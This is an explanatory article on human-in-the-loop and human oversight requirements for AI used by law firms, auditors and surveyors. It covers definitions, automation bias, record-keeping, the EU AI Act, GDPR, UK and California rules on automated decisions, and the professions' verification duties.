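# Human-in-the-loop requirements in AI-assisted professional services, and how firms document human control

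## What "human in the loop" means as a requirement

A human-in-the-loop requirement is a rule that a person must direct, check or be able to overrule an AI system while it works. Law firms, auditors, surveyors and consultants increasingly face such rules because they use AI in work for which a named professional is accountable. In an ordinary case, an associate (a junior lawyer) asks an AI system to draft a memo on a client's lease. She reads the draft, changes two paragraphs and emails it to the client.

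The associate is clearly a human in the loop, but the term covers many different kinds of review. She may have opened every case the memo cites, or she may have read the memo only for tone. She may know lease law well, or she may have joined the property team on Monday. A partner may have read the memo after her. The software may have been set to send it at five o'clock unless she stopped it.

Accountants use the phrase just as loosely. In Accounting Today's *AI in accounting*, Sergio de la Fe of RSM describes a written policy that requires a person to review and approve everything sent to a client. Aisha Tahirkheli of KPMG says that everyone in the firm serves as a human in the loop. OJ Laos of Armanino compares the phrase to calling a product "all natural", since every firm claims it. Botkeeper, which sells accounting software, used the phrase more narrowly, to mean staff review of its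 software's recommendations. Its staff once reviewed every recommendation, later only the transactions where the software was less than 99% confident, and eventually none. People at Botkeeper still answer for the results, but its founder, Enrico Palmerino, no longer claims a human in the loop.

The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates auditors in the UK, gives a firmer definition. Its *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance*, published in March 2026, defines a human in the loop as someone who "directs, authorises or reviews the system's actions or outputs at runtime". Runtime is when the system is doing the job, so the definition excludes the engineers who designed the memo tool and the partner who agreed to buy it. Any one of the three activities is enough. Read literally, the definition includes an associate who typed the prompt but never read the draft, because she directed the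 system. The FRC covers the quality of review separately, in its advice on who should review an output and what they should look for.

The definition also has to cover AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal over several steps and can use tools or take actions by themselves. An agent working on the lease memo might search the firm's files, pick the cases, write the draft and address the email before the associate saw any of it. For agents, the FRC describes a person who may set the goal, supply information, and review or authorise what the agent does at control points, stages where the agent must stop until a person acts.

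### In the loop, on the loop, or only choosing the tool

A human on the loop watches a running system and can step in, but does not approve each output. For example, a law firm might let an AI system answer clients' routine questions about rent dates while a solicitor follows the exchanges. She can correct an answer or switch the system off, but most answers go out without her intervention.

Other people decide only whether to use a system. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*, which an expert group wrote in 2019, list "human-in-command" beside the other two approaches, and the term includes decisions about when and how to use a system. The managing partner who clears the memo tool for lease work makes this kind of decision. The FRC's website has an example in which a person was in charge of using the tool but nobody was in the loop. Someone there chose to have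 an AI tool convert the guidance on AI from PDF to a web page, and the FRC warns readers at the top that no human has verified the result and that the PDF is the official version. That may be a reasonable way to make a web page.

*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) defines a human in the loop broadly, as anyone involved in an individual decision that an algorithm helps to make. This includes many people whom others would place on the loop, a doctor who merely chooses whether to use a diagnostic tool on a patient, and even people who are no use. The three legal scholars chose this breadth because they wanted to study the law as it is, and lawmakers often put people into automated processes without making sure that they can do anything there. A firm that reads "human in the loop" in a client's contract therefore needs to find out which sense the client means.

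"Human oversight" is the wider term, for the whole arrangement of people, powers, tools and procedures by which a firm notices and corrects what an AI system does wrong. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define it as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor a system and intervene when its risks call for it. They judge its effectiveness by whether harm becomes less likely and less severe. They also expect the work to fall to different people. In the law firm, the associate corrects one memo before it goes out. A colleague who looks at three months of memos notices that the tool keeps misreading break clauses, and has it changed. A compliance officer checks that the firm is keeping to its contracts and to the law. When Gaube and colleagues tried out their framework on a hiring process, writing down the roles exposed a risk that responsibility would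 get lost between two formally appointed overseers. (The FRC uses "oversight" more narrowly, for what a person does at an agent's control points.)

Some of these people may work for another company. EU law distinguishes the provider of an AI system from its deployer. The provider develops the system, or has it developed, and supplies it or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer uses the system in its own work. A law firm that licenses the memo tool is a deployer. Its associate can correct a memo, but if the underlying model needs retraining, the firm will probably have to ask the provider. A firm that builds a tool for its own lawyers can be both provider and deployer.

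### A necessary step, or a power to correct

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes a person in the loop from a person on the loop by whether the process would have produced its output without them. If it would not, the person is in the loop. If the process runs by default and the person can prevent, change or override the result, the person is on the loop. This causal test replaces the image of someone standing "in" or "on" a loop, which gives little help with borderline cases.

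The test separates two arrangements that look almost the same on a screen. In one, the memo waits until the associate clicks "approve". In the other, it goes to the client after thirty minutes unless she clicks "stop", even if she is at lunch. An older scale of automation that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000 places approval and a time-limited veto at adjacent levels, as if the veto gave the machine only a little more authority. Baum and Laux argue that the veto gives the person a different kind of role.

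When a firm applies the test, the result depends on when the human reviews the work and where the process is taken to begin and end. A partner who reviews a batch of memos on Friday before any are sent can still change them, whereas a partner who reads last week's sent memos can improve only future ones. The associate is needed to send the memo, but the system may have chosen on its own which cases to discuss. Crootof and colleagues illustrate this second point with a lift. If the task is moving the car between floors, no human has been in the loop since lift operators left, but if the task includes choosing the floor, every passenger is in the loop.

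Nothing gets past the gate without a human act, but that doesn't necessarily make it the safer design. The test establishes only that the output needs her click, not that her click depends on what the memo says. If she would approve any draft the system put in front of her, her presence only delays the memo. Baum and Laux use the term "overseer" only for someone who has been prepared for the job and can watch the system and intervene, so as to reduce its risks substantially. They argue that such a person can protect better than a compulsory signature, even if nobody needs that person's approval. They also argue that, in EU law, effective oversight under the AI Act may protect people more than the mere human presence that the wording of data protection law seems to require.

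Suppose the tool drafts 1,000 memos and 50 of them contain a serious error. An associate who approves all 1,000 unread stops none of the errors. A supervising solicitor, who has no duty to approve anything, opens the 200 drafts that look riskiest. If 30 of the bad memos are among them and she spots two in three, she stops 20, and the other 30 still reach clients. An associate who read every draft and was equally good at spotting errors would stop about 33. Optional review therefore stops more errors than required approval only when the approval has become a formality.

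Gates tend to become formalities, partly because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output even when there is evidence that it is wrong. Researchers have measured this bias in experiments, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, treats it as an established problem. Fox Rothschild's summary *12 Myths About Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Systems* (2025) lists the idea that automation does not affect human judgement among the beliefs the EDPS rejects. Boredom probably contributes too. David Wood, an accounting professor at Brigham Young University, told Accounting Today that people who get a routine task "just click and click" without thinking. People easily become rubber stampers, especially when the system is complex or highly specialised, according to a 2025 post on the constitutional law site Verfassungsblog.

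Someone who switches from doing the work to only watching it has to stay alert without the engagement that comes from doing it, and gets less practice. Baum and Laux take this point from Lisanne Bainbridge, who argued in 1983 that automation often makes the remaining human job harder.

In small teams, one person often has to both use the tool and check its output. An associate working on a lease prompts the tool, edits the draft and is then supposed to judge it as an outsider would. By then, her view of the lease may come largely from the draft itself, leaving her little to check it against. Baum and Laux accept that a firm sometimes has no one else to do the checking. They suggest having someone independent look for patterns across many outputs, as a more distant check, and designing the software to show where the user's judgement disagrees with an independent benchmark.

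### What the person is there for

Whether a human-in-the-loop arrangement works depends on its purpose, which rule-makers often don't state. Crootof and colleagues identify nine roles that the human may have, some more admirable than others. The person may be there to slow a process down, to protect a job, or to show that somebody did something about the risk. Crootof and colleagues call this last role the "stand-in" and suspect that it is common. For professional firms, four purposes matter most.

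The obvious one is catching errors. The memo may cite a case that does not exist. It may also state the law correctly and still be wrong for this client, who signed a side letter that the system never saw. Or the system may carry a bias from its training data. A human check can help with all of these without coming close to curing them. Crootof and colleagues recount how Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to accuse people of benefit fraud. A later audit found that 93% of the fully automated accusations were wrong. Where a human had reviewed the case, 44% were still wrong. (The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, so the gap is not a clean measure of what the reviewers added.)

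A requirement may instead exist to keep someone answerable. A client who loses money because of a bad memo wants to be able to hold a lawyer to account, and a lawyer who knows this may read more carefully. This is fair if the lawyer has the power, information and time to reach her own decision. Otherwise she becomes what M.C. Elish and Tim Hwang call a "liability sponge", someone who takes the blame for a result she could not affect. Gaube and colleagues regard this as the most serious failure of oversight, because everyone else believes that a human is in control.

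Another reason to require a human is respect for the person affected. Suppose a consultancy uses AI to advise an employer on whom to dismiss. Some people hold that such a serious decision is degrading if no human makes it, however accurate it is. Crootof and colleagues find it easier to accept the more modest argument that a human can listen, consider individual circumstances and give reasons that the employee can contest. An adviser who reads out the system's reasons and cannot change the result only appears to do these things.

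Preserving professional judgement comes up much more in the professions than in the general literature. The Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors (RICS), which sets standards for surveyors worldwide, builds its approach on it. In RICS's *Responsible use of AI elevates surveyors' professional judgement*, surveyors must use their judgement to frame the work before the system starts and must take responsibility for the result afterwards. The FRC also mentions the risk that human knowledge and expertise erode over time. If a firm's associates only ever correct drafts, in ten years it may have few partners who can tell a good draft from a bad one.

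An arrangement can serve one of these purposes and fail another. A partner who signs every memo without reading it is answerable for all of them but catches no errors. If a firm had a second AI system check each memo and a specialist review the disagreements, it might catch more errors than the associate did, but the associate would learn no lease law. In the dismissal case, a careful quarterly statistical audit could remove a bias from the system, but no employee would get a hearing.

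### Three kinds of record

Rules increasingly require firms to prove human control in writing, but the documents can differ from how the work is actually done. The law firm DLA Piper warns that a governance document may describe a person as "in the loop" when the real workflow gives that person too little time and information. The EDPS (2026) wants organisations to define and document oversight clearly in every case, with more formal and robust processes where the risk to people is high.

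For this purpose, firms keep records about their own rules, each AI system and each piece of work. Surveyors have to keep all three kinds under the RICS standard in force since 9 March 2026, *Responsible use of artificial intelligence in surveying practice* by Pullinger and Rowlands (2025). The firm needs a policy that states, among other things, how human control and judgement interact with its AI systems. For each system with a material effect on its services, it needs a register entry that gives the system's purpose and next review date. If it bought the system, it also has to record what it learned about it before the purchase. For an individual output that matters to the service, a named surveyor generally has to prepare or supervise a written decision on whether the output is reliable enough to use.

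The records can be kept in more than one place. The FRC gives the example of a tool that summarises a company's board minutes for its auditors. The auditor records in the audit file that the team used the tool and how the summary affected the rest of the work and the conclusions about the minutes. The firm keeps the remaining documentation on the tool centrally, so each audit team does not have to write it again.

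If the lease memo turns out to be wrong, the client's new lawyers will want the policy, the register and the associate's note on the client's file. The policy will show that associates had to open every case a memo cited. The register and its supporting papers should show whether anyone had approved the tool for lease work, and after what tests. Only the note, if she wrote one, will show whether the associate opened the cases cited in this memo that afternoon.

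## Which laws require a human, and what they demand of that person

No general law in the EU, the UK or California requires a person to check every AI output that leaves a professional firm. The associate who emails a client an unread lease memo may breach her professional body's rules, but she has probably not broken the EU's AI Act or the data protection rules on automated decisions. Those laws mostly apply when a system helps to settle what happens to an individual, such as whether someone gets a job or a loan. A firm can find out where it stands by asking four questions in order:

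1. Does the system make a decision about an individual, or produce a score or ranking on which someone else bases one?
2. Does that decision have a legal effect on the person, or a similarly significant one?
3. Is the use on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses?
4. Is the firm the system's provider or only its deployer?

Data protection law treats significant decisions about individuals differently depending on whether a person had a real part in them. The AI Act requires human oversight for uses on its high-risk list and gives providers and deployers different duties. Software that ranks job applicants falls under both.

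Article 2 of the AI Act also covers providers and deployers outside the EU if people use the system's output inside it. A London firm that uses AI to rank applicants for its Paris office is therefore a deployer under EU law. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the article with the latest changes marked.

### Which uses are high-risk

Annex III of the AI Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas, including employment, education, access to essential services such as credit, and the administration of justice. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat the list as exhaustive. A tool that summarises leases or picks invoices for an auditor to test is not high-risk merely because a mistake would be expensive. Most drafting and research in a professional firm is therefore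 outside the high-risk rules.

Firms are more likely to use software on the high-risk list when managing their own staff. In one example on the European Commission's *Employment* page, a law firm's software scores associates on billing hours, turnaround times, replies to emails and participation in firm activities, then uses the score to assign client matters. The Commission considers this high-risk because it affects the associates' present work and their careers. Software that ranks applicants is also high-risk, even if recruiters can override the ranking. Software that books interviews or checks an applicant's bar membership against the official register is exempt.

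The exemptions come from Article 6(3), which the Commission calls the "filter". A provider can use it for a system that performs a narrow procedural task, improves work a person has already finished, looks for patterns in past human decisions, or does preparatory work for an assessment. A provider can never use it for a system that profiles people, which means using their personal data to evaluate things like their performance or reliability. A system that ranks applicants on their CVs and test answers almost certainly profiles them.

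Adding a human reviewer does not take a system off the high-risk list. The Commission reasons that classification depends on the system's purpose, which a reviewer does not change. The reviewer's role can help show that the system does only procedural or preparatory work, but a provider can't reclassify a ranking tool as low-risk by writing "a recruiter must approve all results" in the manual.

General-purpose assistants are harder to classify. If a provider markets one for every kind of work and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat those uses as part of its intended purpose, particularly where they are feasible and foreseeable. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the sales material shows the assistant sorting CVs. If the provider has properly excluded recruitment and a partner uses the assistant to sort CVs anyway, the firm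 may take on the provider's duties.

Client work can also be on the list. A consultancy that shortlists candidates for a client uses a recruitment system just as the client's own staff would. Scoring an individual's creditworthiness is high-risk, but scoring a company's from its accounts is not. The entry on justice covers systems that help judges research the law and apply it to the facts, and the European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* page gives no example of a lawyer preparing a client's case. A partner who sits as an arbitrator needs to be more careful because, as Aceris Law explain, the draft guidelines extend this entry to arbitration and mediation bodies if the outcome has legal effects for the parties.

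All of this rests on a draft that the Commission published in May 2026. The Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026, according to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a guide from the compliance software company Secure Privacy. The final version will not be binding either, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### What the AI Act requires of an overseer

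Article 14 is mainly a rule about design. The provider of a high-risk system must build it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The European Commission's *Article 14* page, which has the text as amended in July 2026, lists what the system must enable those people to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to notice when it behaves oddly
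- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse what it produces
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state.

For a ranking tool, a safe state might mean that every application stays open and no rejection emails go out. The item on automation bias is the weakest of the five, because a recruiter can know about the bias and still trust the score.

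Article 14 requires human approval of each output only for some systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data. For those systems, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses. For other systems, a person on the loop, who watches the system without approving each output, might be enough. The Act requires oversight measures to match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use, so a firm would still have to explain why watching was enough for a system that turns down job applicants.

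The provider can build an oversight measure into the product, specify one for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, it might design a screen that shows the reasons for each score and instruct the firm to have a second recruiter read a share of the rejected applications. If the firm ignores that instruction, it breaches its own duty under Article 26 to follow the instructions for use.

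According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the deployer must also assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and give them the support they need. A trainee who has to ask a partner before moving an applicant up the list does not have the authority, and a partner who has never seen the tool's instructions lacks the training. The Act leaves the firm free to organise its own staff, so it does not specify a job title, qualification or number of hours.

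The deployer must also monitor the system in use. If the firm has reason to think that the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. The firm must make sure that any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative. It must tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to make or assist decisions about them. Before using such a system on its own staff, it must tell them and their representatives.

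Article 12 requires that a high-risk system be technically able to log events automatically throughout its life. Article 26 requires the deployer to keep the logs it controls for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. When the software runs on the vendor's servers, the firm may control very few of the logs. A log may also show only that a recruiter clicked "reject" at 4.02 pm, without showing what she read first.

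These duties do not yet apply. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the regulation took effect on 27 July 2026. The duties will now start on 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone systems in Annex III, which include recruitment tools, and on 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as machinery. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes a grace period for systems supplied before the rules start, which lasts until their design changes significantly. A firm that buys a ranking tool in early 2027 may therefore have to use its contract to get what the Act would not yet require the vendor to provide.

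### The GDPR and decisions by software alone

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has a legal or similarly significant effect on them. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. When the organisation relies on the contract or on consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. Article 22 does not apply if a human really makes the decision, though the rest of the GDPR still does.

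That gives firms a reason to claim that a human decides. In 2018 the EU's data protection authorities tried to prevent empty claims with their *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling*. Under the guidelines, the oversight must be more than a token gesture, and the person must consider all the relevant data and have the authority and competence to change the decision.

The Court of Justice closed another loophole in December 2023, when it ruled in *SCHUFA* (case C-634/21) that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay a debt. A lender had turned a woman down after receiving information about her from SCHUFA, and she asked the agency how it had reached her score. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, nobody would have to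 answer for the score under Article 22. The lender might have a human in the process but not know how the score was calculated, while the agency would know but could say that it had only supplied a number.

*SCHUFA* matters to firms that produce scores for others. Suppose a consultancy uses AI to rank a client's employees for redundancy, and the client dismisses the bottom thirty. The client's managers sign the dismissal letters, but if they simply follow the ranking, a court could treat the ranking as the decision. The ruling concerned credit scores, and it sets no threshold for how heavily a client must rely on a score before this happens. The consultancy often won't know how its client uses the ranking unless it asks.

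The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, fined Uber €824,990,000 in a decision dated 17 August 2026, the largest penalty so far for automated decisions, according to Sterling's Reuters report, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. The case began with a complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers to the French authority, the CNIL, which worked with the Dutch on the investigation. According to the CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), Uber's systems, without any human intervention, deactivated drivers' accounts temporarily on suspicion of fraud, and temporarily or permanently for low customer ratings. The CNIL explains that the effect was significant because drivers could not earn while their accounts were blocked.

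The Dutch authority also said that Uber did not sufficiently inform drivers about these decisions, according to a statement quoted in Security Affairs' *When the Algorithm Fires You*. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* reports that the conduct took place from 2018 to 2022. Uber told Reuters that it would appeal.

Because no human took part, the case is of little help to a firm whose recruiter clicks through a list. It is more useful on significance, since even a temporary suspension counted. If a firm lets software lock a contractor out of paid work while it looks into a problem, the lock may therefore be significant even if it is brief.

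### The UK test of meaningful involvement

The UK kept its own version of Article 22 after Brexit, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (DUAA) replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* explains that this moved the UK from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive regime built on safeguards. A UK firm can now let software alone reject job applicants in many cases, as long as it provides the safeguards.

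Under Article 22A of the UK GDPR, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Article 22B keeps tighter limits on solely automated decisions that use sensitive information, such as data on health or ethnic origin. Article 22C requires the organisation to tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Article 22D allows the government to specify by regulations when human involvement does or does not count as meaningful, so the Article 22A test could change without a new Act.

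*What are the ADM safeguards?*, a page on automated decision-making (ADM) from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, distinguishes human involvement from human intervention. Involvement happens while the decision is being made and can take the decision outside the rules on solely automated decisions, whereas intervention is a review that the person affected can request after a solely automated decision. A firm must offer an appeal if the software decided alone, but offering one doesn't make up for missing involvement.

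The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) explains what counts as meaningful human involvement. The reviewer should assess the decision while the review can still affect the outcome, and should have the discretion and authority to alter it. They should be trained and qualified to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks, and should consider the data and factors behind the decision. This applies to every decision about a person, so spot checks are not enough, because the unchecked decisions have no human involvement. The firm should record how the reviewer was involved.

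Someone who only enters the data or only designed the system does not count. This is narrower than the FRC's definition of a human in the loop, which includes anyone who directs the system.

Some automatic steps are not decisions by the system. The ICO's example is a shop that chooses in advance which payment cards to accept and has software apply the rule. A firm that automatically turns away applicants who answer "no" when asked whether they hold a law degree is probably similar, since a person set the rule and the software applies it without evaluating the applicant. A system that infers from an essay whether applicants are "resourceful" does evaluate them.

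The ICO published this guidance as a draft on 31 March 2026, and ICO (2026) gives 29 May as the closing date for consultation. Edwin Coe's *AI and recruitment*, a law firm's note, expected the final version later in 2026, followed by a statutory code of practice. Until the final text appears, the criteria are the regulator's proposed reading of Article 22A, which is binding law. Waiting would be risky for a firm, because the ICO had already told organisations under the old Article 22 that approving decisions without real review does not count as human involvement.

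### California's definition

California defines human involvement in the regulation itself. The California Privacy Protection Agency's rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in significant decisions about people. Technology "substantially" replaces it when a business uses the output to decide without human involvement. Faegre Drinker's *CPPA Approves Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology* quotes the three-part definition of human involvement. The reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output to make the decision, review and analyse the output together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

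A reviewer who sees only a score of 62 out of 100 would struggle to meet this definition. She has to know whether 62 is a percentile, a predicted probability or a mark against a checklist, and also look at the application. If she does, the system falls outside the rules on automated decisions, and the business doesn't have to provide the notices or meet the other duties they impose. Wilson Elser's *California's ADMT Regulations* gives the compliance date as 1 January 2027, eleven months before the AI Act's high-risk duties begin.

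### One firm, four sets of rules

| Rules | What the person must know | What the person must see | What the person must be able to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 (from 2 December 2027) | The system's capacities and limits, how to interpret its output, and the risk of automation bias | How the system is operating, well enough to notice anomalies | Decide not to use it, override or reverse an output, and stop the system |
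| EU GDPR, Article 22 (since 2018) | Enough to judge the decision competently | All the relevant data | Change the decision |
| UK GDPR, Article 22A (since 5 February 2026), as the ICO's draft reads it | The system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks | The data and factors behind the decision | Alter the decision before it takes effect, in every case |
| California's automated decision rules (from 1 January 2027) | How to interpret and use the output | The output and any other relevant information | Make or change the decision on the basis of her analysis |

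Suppose a law firm with offices in London, Dublin and Los Angeles receives 600 applications for trainee posts, and is large enough for California's privacy law to cover it. The firm licenses a tool that scores each application and marks 120 green, 180 amber and 300 red. A recruiter can see every score and application and can change any result. She reads the green applications closely and most of the amber ones. She glances at the red ones and rejects them all in ten minutes, or two seconds each.

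She has the necessary access and authority, but she used them for only some applicants. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* page describes an almost identical case and treats the red rejections as solely automated. Her careful review of the green applications does not change this, because each decision has to pass the test separately. The Los Angeles rejections probably fail California's definition too, because she analysed nothing before making them.

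If she spent four minutes on each red application, the firm would need another twenty hours of her time. For the London posts, the firm can either give her those hours or accept that the software decides and provide the Article 22C safeguards. For the Dublin posts, it would need one of the GDPR's exceptions before it could let the software decide. Under the 2018 guidelines, automated shortlisting may be necessary for a contract when a business receives tens of thousands of applications. A firm with a few hundred would find it much harder to argue necessity, because a person could read them all.

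From 2 December 2027, the AI Act would add duties beyond reading every application. The recruiter could spend four careful minutes on each one and still miss that the tool marks down almost everyone who has taken a career break, because she sees them one at a time. Someone would have to check for patterns across all 600 applications and have the authority to stop the tool while the firm investigates. The firm would also have to tell applicants about the tool and keep the logs it controls. If those logs record 300 rejections in ten minutes, a rejected applicant's lawyer could use them to show that nobody read the applications.

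## What the professions' own rules require

The associate's lease memo falls outside the laws on high-risk AI and automated decisions, but her professional rules apply as soon as she uses it for a client. Those rules cover her work, whatever tools she uses. A solicitor is already responsible for a memo that a trainee drafts for her, so her regulator did not need a new rule to make her responsible for one drafted by software. Auditors and surveyors are in much the same position. The FRC has explained to auditors how their existing duties apply to AI, while RICS has gone further and given surveyors a list of new obligations.

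### Lawyers and the people who help them

Each US state sets its own rules for lawyers, and most base them on the American Bar Association's (ABA) Model Rules of Professional Conduct. The ABA's Formal Opinion 512, published in July 2024, explains how the Model Rules apply to generative AI. The opinion does not bind any state, but it is the natural starting point for a US firm.

The duty of competence requires a lawyer to reasonably understand what the particular tool can and cannot do. She doesn't have to become an expert, and she can draw on the knowledge of someone who is. She must also verify the output, to a degree that depends on the tool and the task. In the ABA's example, a lawyer wants summaries of many long contracts. If she first tests the tool on a smaller set, reads those contracts herself and finds the summaries accurate, she does not necessarily have to read all the rest.

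This concession is sensible, but a small test is limited evidence of accuracy. If a lawyer checks 50 summaries and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be nearly 6% (at the 95% confidence level), or almost 60 bad summaries in a set of 1,000. The ABA also says a lawyer may not rely on the tool alone to advise a client, negotiate a claim or do anything else that needs her own judgement, however much she has tested it.

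The duty of supervision extends to the rest of the firm. Model Rule 5.1 covers managers and supervisors of other lawyers, and Rule 5.3 covers help from people who are not lawyers, including outside suppliers. Under Opinion 512, the firm's managers must set clear policies on permitted uses of generative AI. Supervisors must make reasonable efforts to ensure that lawyers and other staff meet their professional obligations when they use it, including by training them. A partner therefore has duties concerning the associate who uses the memo tool, even if the partner has never used it.

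The English High Court took a similar position in *Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025), a judgment on two cases in which lawyers had put false citations before a court. It held that anyone who uses AI for legal research has a professional duty to check the results against authoritative sources before using them in court or to advise a client. Such sources include the National Archives' database of judgments and the databases of reputable legal publishers, so asking the same chatbot whether its cases are real would not count as a check. The duty therefore covers the associate's memo even if the lease never leads to a lawsuit.

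The duty also falls on a lawyer who relies on someone else's AI-assisted research. The High Court compared this to relying on a trainee's work. In one matter before the court, a barrister had drafted a housing claim that cited five cases that did not exist. The law centre that had instructed her did not usually check specialist barristers' citations, and it had not occurred to anyone there that a barrister might cite invented cases. The opposing council could not find the cases. The law centre's chief executive has since told his colleagues to check every citation a barrister supplies.

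Heads of chambers, managing partners and others who lead legal organisations must also take "practical and effective measures" to ensure that everyone providing legal services understands and meets their obligations when using AI. In future cases of this kind, the court expects to ask whether leaders have done so. It did not list the measures, but it remarked that there was already no shortage of guidance on the risks, so a managing partner who has only circulated more guidance may not satisfy the court.

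In the same case, records helped to clear the law centre's paralegal. An earlier judge had seen an evasive email, apparently from her, about the fake cases. Her call notes and the internal emails later showed that the barrister had drafted it and that her supervisor had told her to send it. The High Court found that she was not at fault in any way.

Newer guidance for lawyers follows the structure of existing conduct rules. The New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers' Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which its House of Delegates approved on 31 October, have headings that include competence, diligence, communication and fees, in the same order as the state's conduct rules. Verification of AI-assisted work comes under diligence.

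### Certifying what goes to court

Some courts want lawyers to confirm in writing that a person checked their filings. On 20 November 2026, the US Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit posted a rule for filings that use AI. Lawyers and people who represent themselves must certify that a human has verified all authorities and quotations, according to *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule* (Henderson, 2026). From the start of 2027, the court can penalise violations, up to dismissing the appeal.

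The version the court released for comment in September would have required a human to verify more than citations. InternetUA's *У США юристів можуть зобов'язати перевіряти всі судові документи* (2026), a Ukrainian report based on Reuters, also lists the legal analysis and compliance with procedural and ethical requirements. A reviewer would have to read each cited case to check that it supports the argument, which takes longer than confirming that the case exists.

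The Tenth Circuit is the first of the 13 federal appeals courts to adopt a separate requirement for AI. The Fifth Circuit planned one in 2024 but dropped it after lawyers objected that the existing rules were enough. The Tenth Circuit's clerk, Chris Wolpert, accepted that lawyers already had to check their filings. He told Reuters that the court acted because it kept seeing AI-assisted filings that nobody had checked properly.

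State courts have taken different routes:

- Connecticut's judges require filers to verify independently all citations, authorities and evidence that generative AI produces, according to Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings*.
- Florida's Supreme Court has issued a rule on invented material in filings, as Rabb (2026), in *Florida Supreme Court Posts New Rule on AI Hallucinations in Court Filings*, reports.
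- New York's courts published a guide for attorneys in October 2026. Lawyers need not disclose that they used AI, but they must verify every citation and document the check, according to The Professions Cloud's *New York Courts' AI Guide for Attorneys* (2026).

A firm that files in several states therefore can't rely on one standard form.

England is moving towards requiring declarations about AI from witnesses but not from lawyers. The Civil Justice Council, which advises on the civil courts, published its final report on AI use in October 2026. Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use* describes 15 recommendations, none of which would create a general requirement for lawyers to declare that they used AI for statements of case or skeleton arguments (written outlines of a party's case). The council also rejected a general requirement to name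 the tools. Lawyers would remain responsible for accuracy under their existing obligations, and a new practice direction, a supplement to the court rules, would set out the court's approach to verification in one place.

Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use" to court* (2026) reports a recommendation that witnesses of fact declare that AI has not generated or influenced the substance of their statements, because the evidence should be in their own words. Experts would have to disclose any use of AI that generated or influenced the substance of their reports, in enough detail for the other side to test the evidence. A surveyor who gives expert evidence in a rent dispute could therefore have to disclose a use of AI that the solicitor instructing her would not have to disclose. The committee that writes the civil court rules has yet to act on these recommendations.

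### Auditors: the firm and the engagement partner

Two international standards divide responsibility for an audit tool between the firm and the partner in charge of the audit. Both predate the spread of generative AI.

The International Standard on Quality Management 1 (ISQM 1) requires a firm to set objectives for the quality of its work, identify what could prevent it from meeting them, respond to those risks and monitor whether the responses work. The standard covers technology as one of the firm's resources, so the firm must obtain or develop appropriate tools, maintain them and use them properly. The chief executive or managing partner is ultimately responsible for the quality management system, and the firm must evaluate the whole system at least once a year.

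Suppose an audit firm adopts an AI tool that reads a company's sales contracts and extracts the terms that determine when the company can record revenue. One risk is that the tool overlooks clauses allowing customers to return goods. The firm might respond by testing the tool on contracts its staff have already read, limiting it to the types of contract on which it did well, and training teams to look for return clauses themselves. The firm would then compare the tool's results with the contracts from a few finished audits.

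International Standard on Auditing 220 (ISA 220) requires the engagement partner, who is responsible for the individual audit, to determine that her team has suitable resources, including technology. She must also take responsibility for directing and supervising the team and reviewing its work. The firm's approval of the contract tool is not enough to establish that it suits her audit. If the firm tested it on standard supply agreements and her client is a film distributor with individually negotiated royalty deals, she has good reason to doubt that the tests apply.

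ISA 220 requires the engagement partner to review the documents on significant matters and significant judgements, but not every document. More junior reviewers cover much of the rest. Before signing the audit report, the partner must be satisfied that the team has enough appropriate evidence. The standard's guidance also lists automation bias as something that can impair an auditor's judgement.

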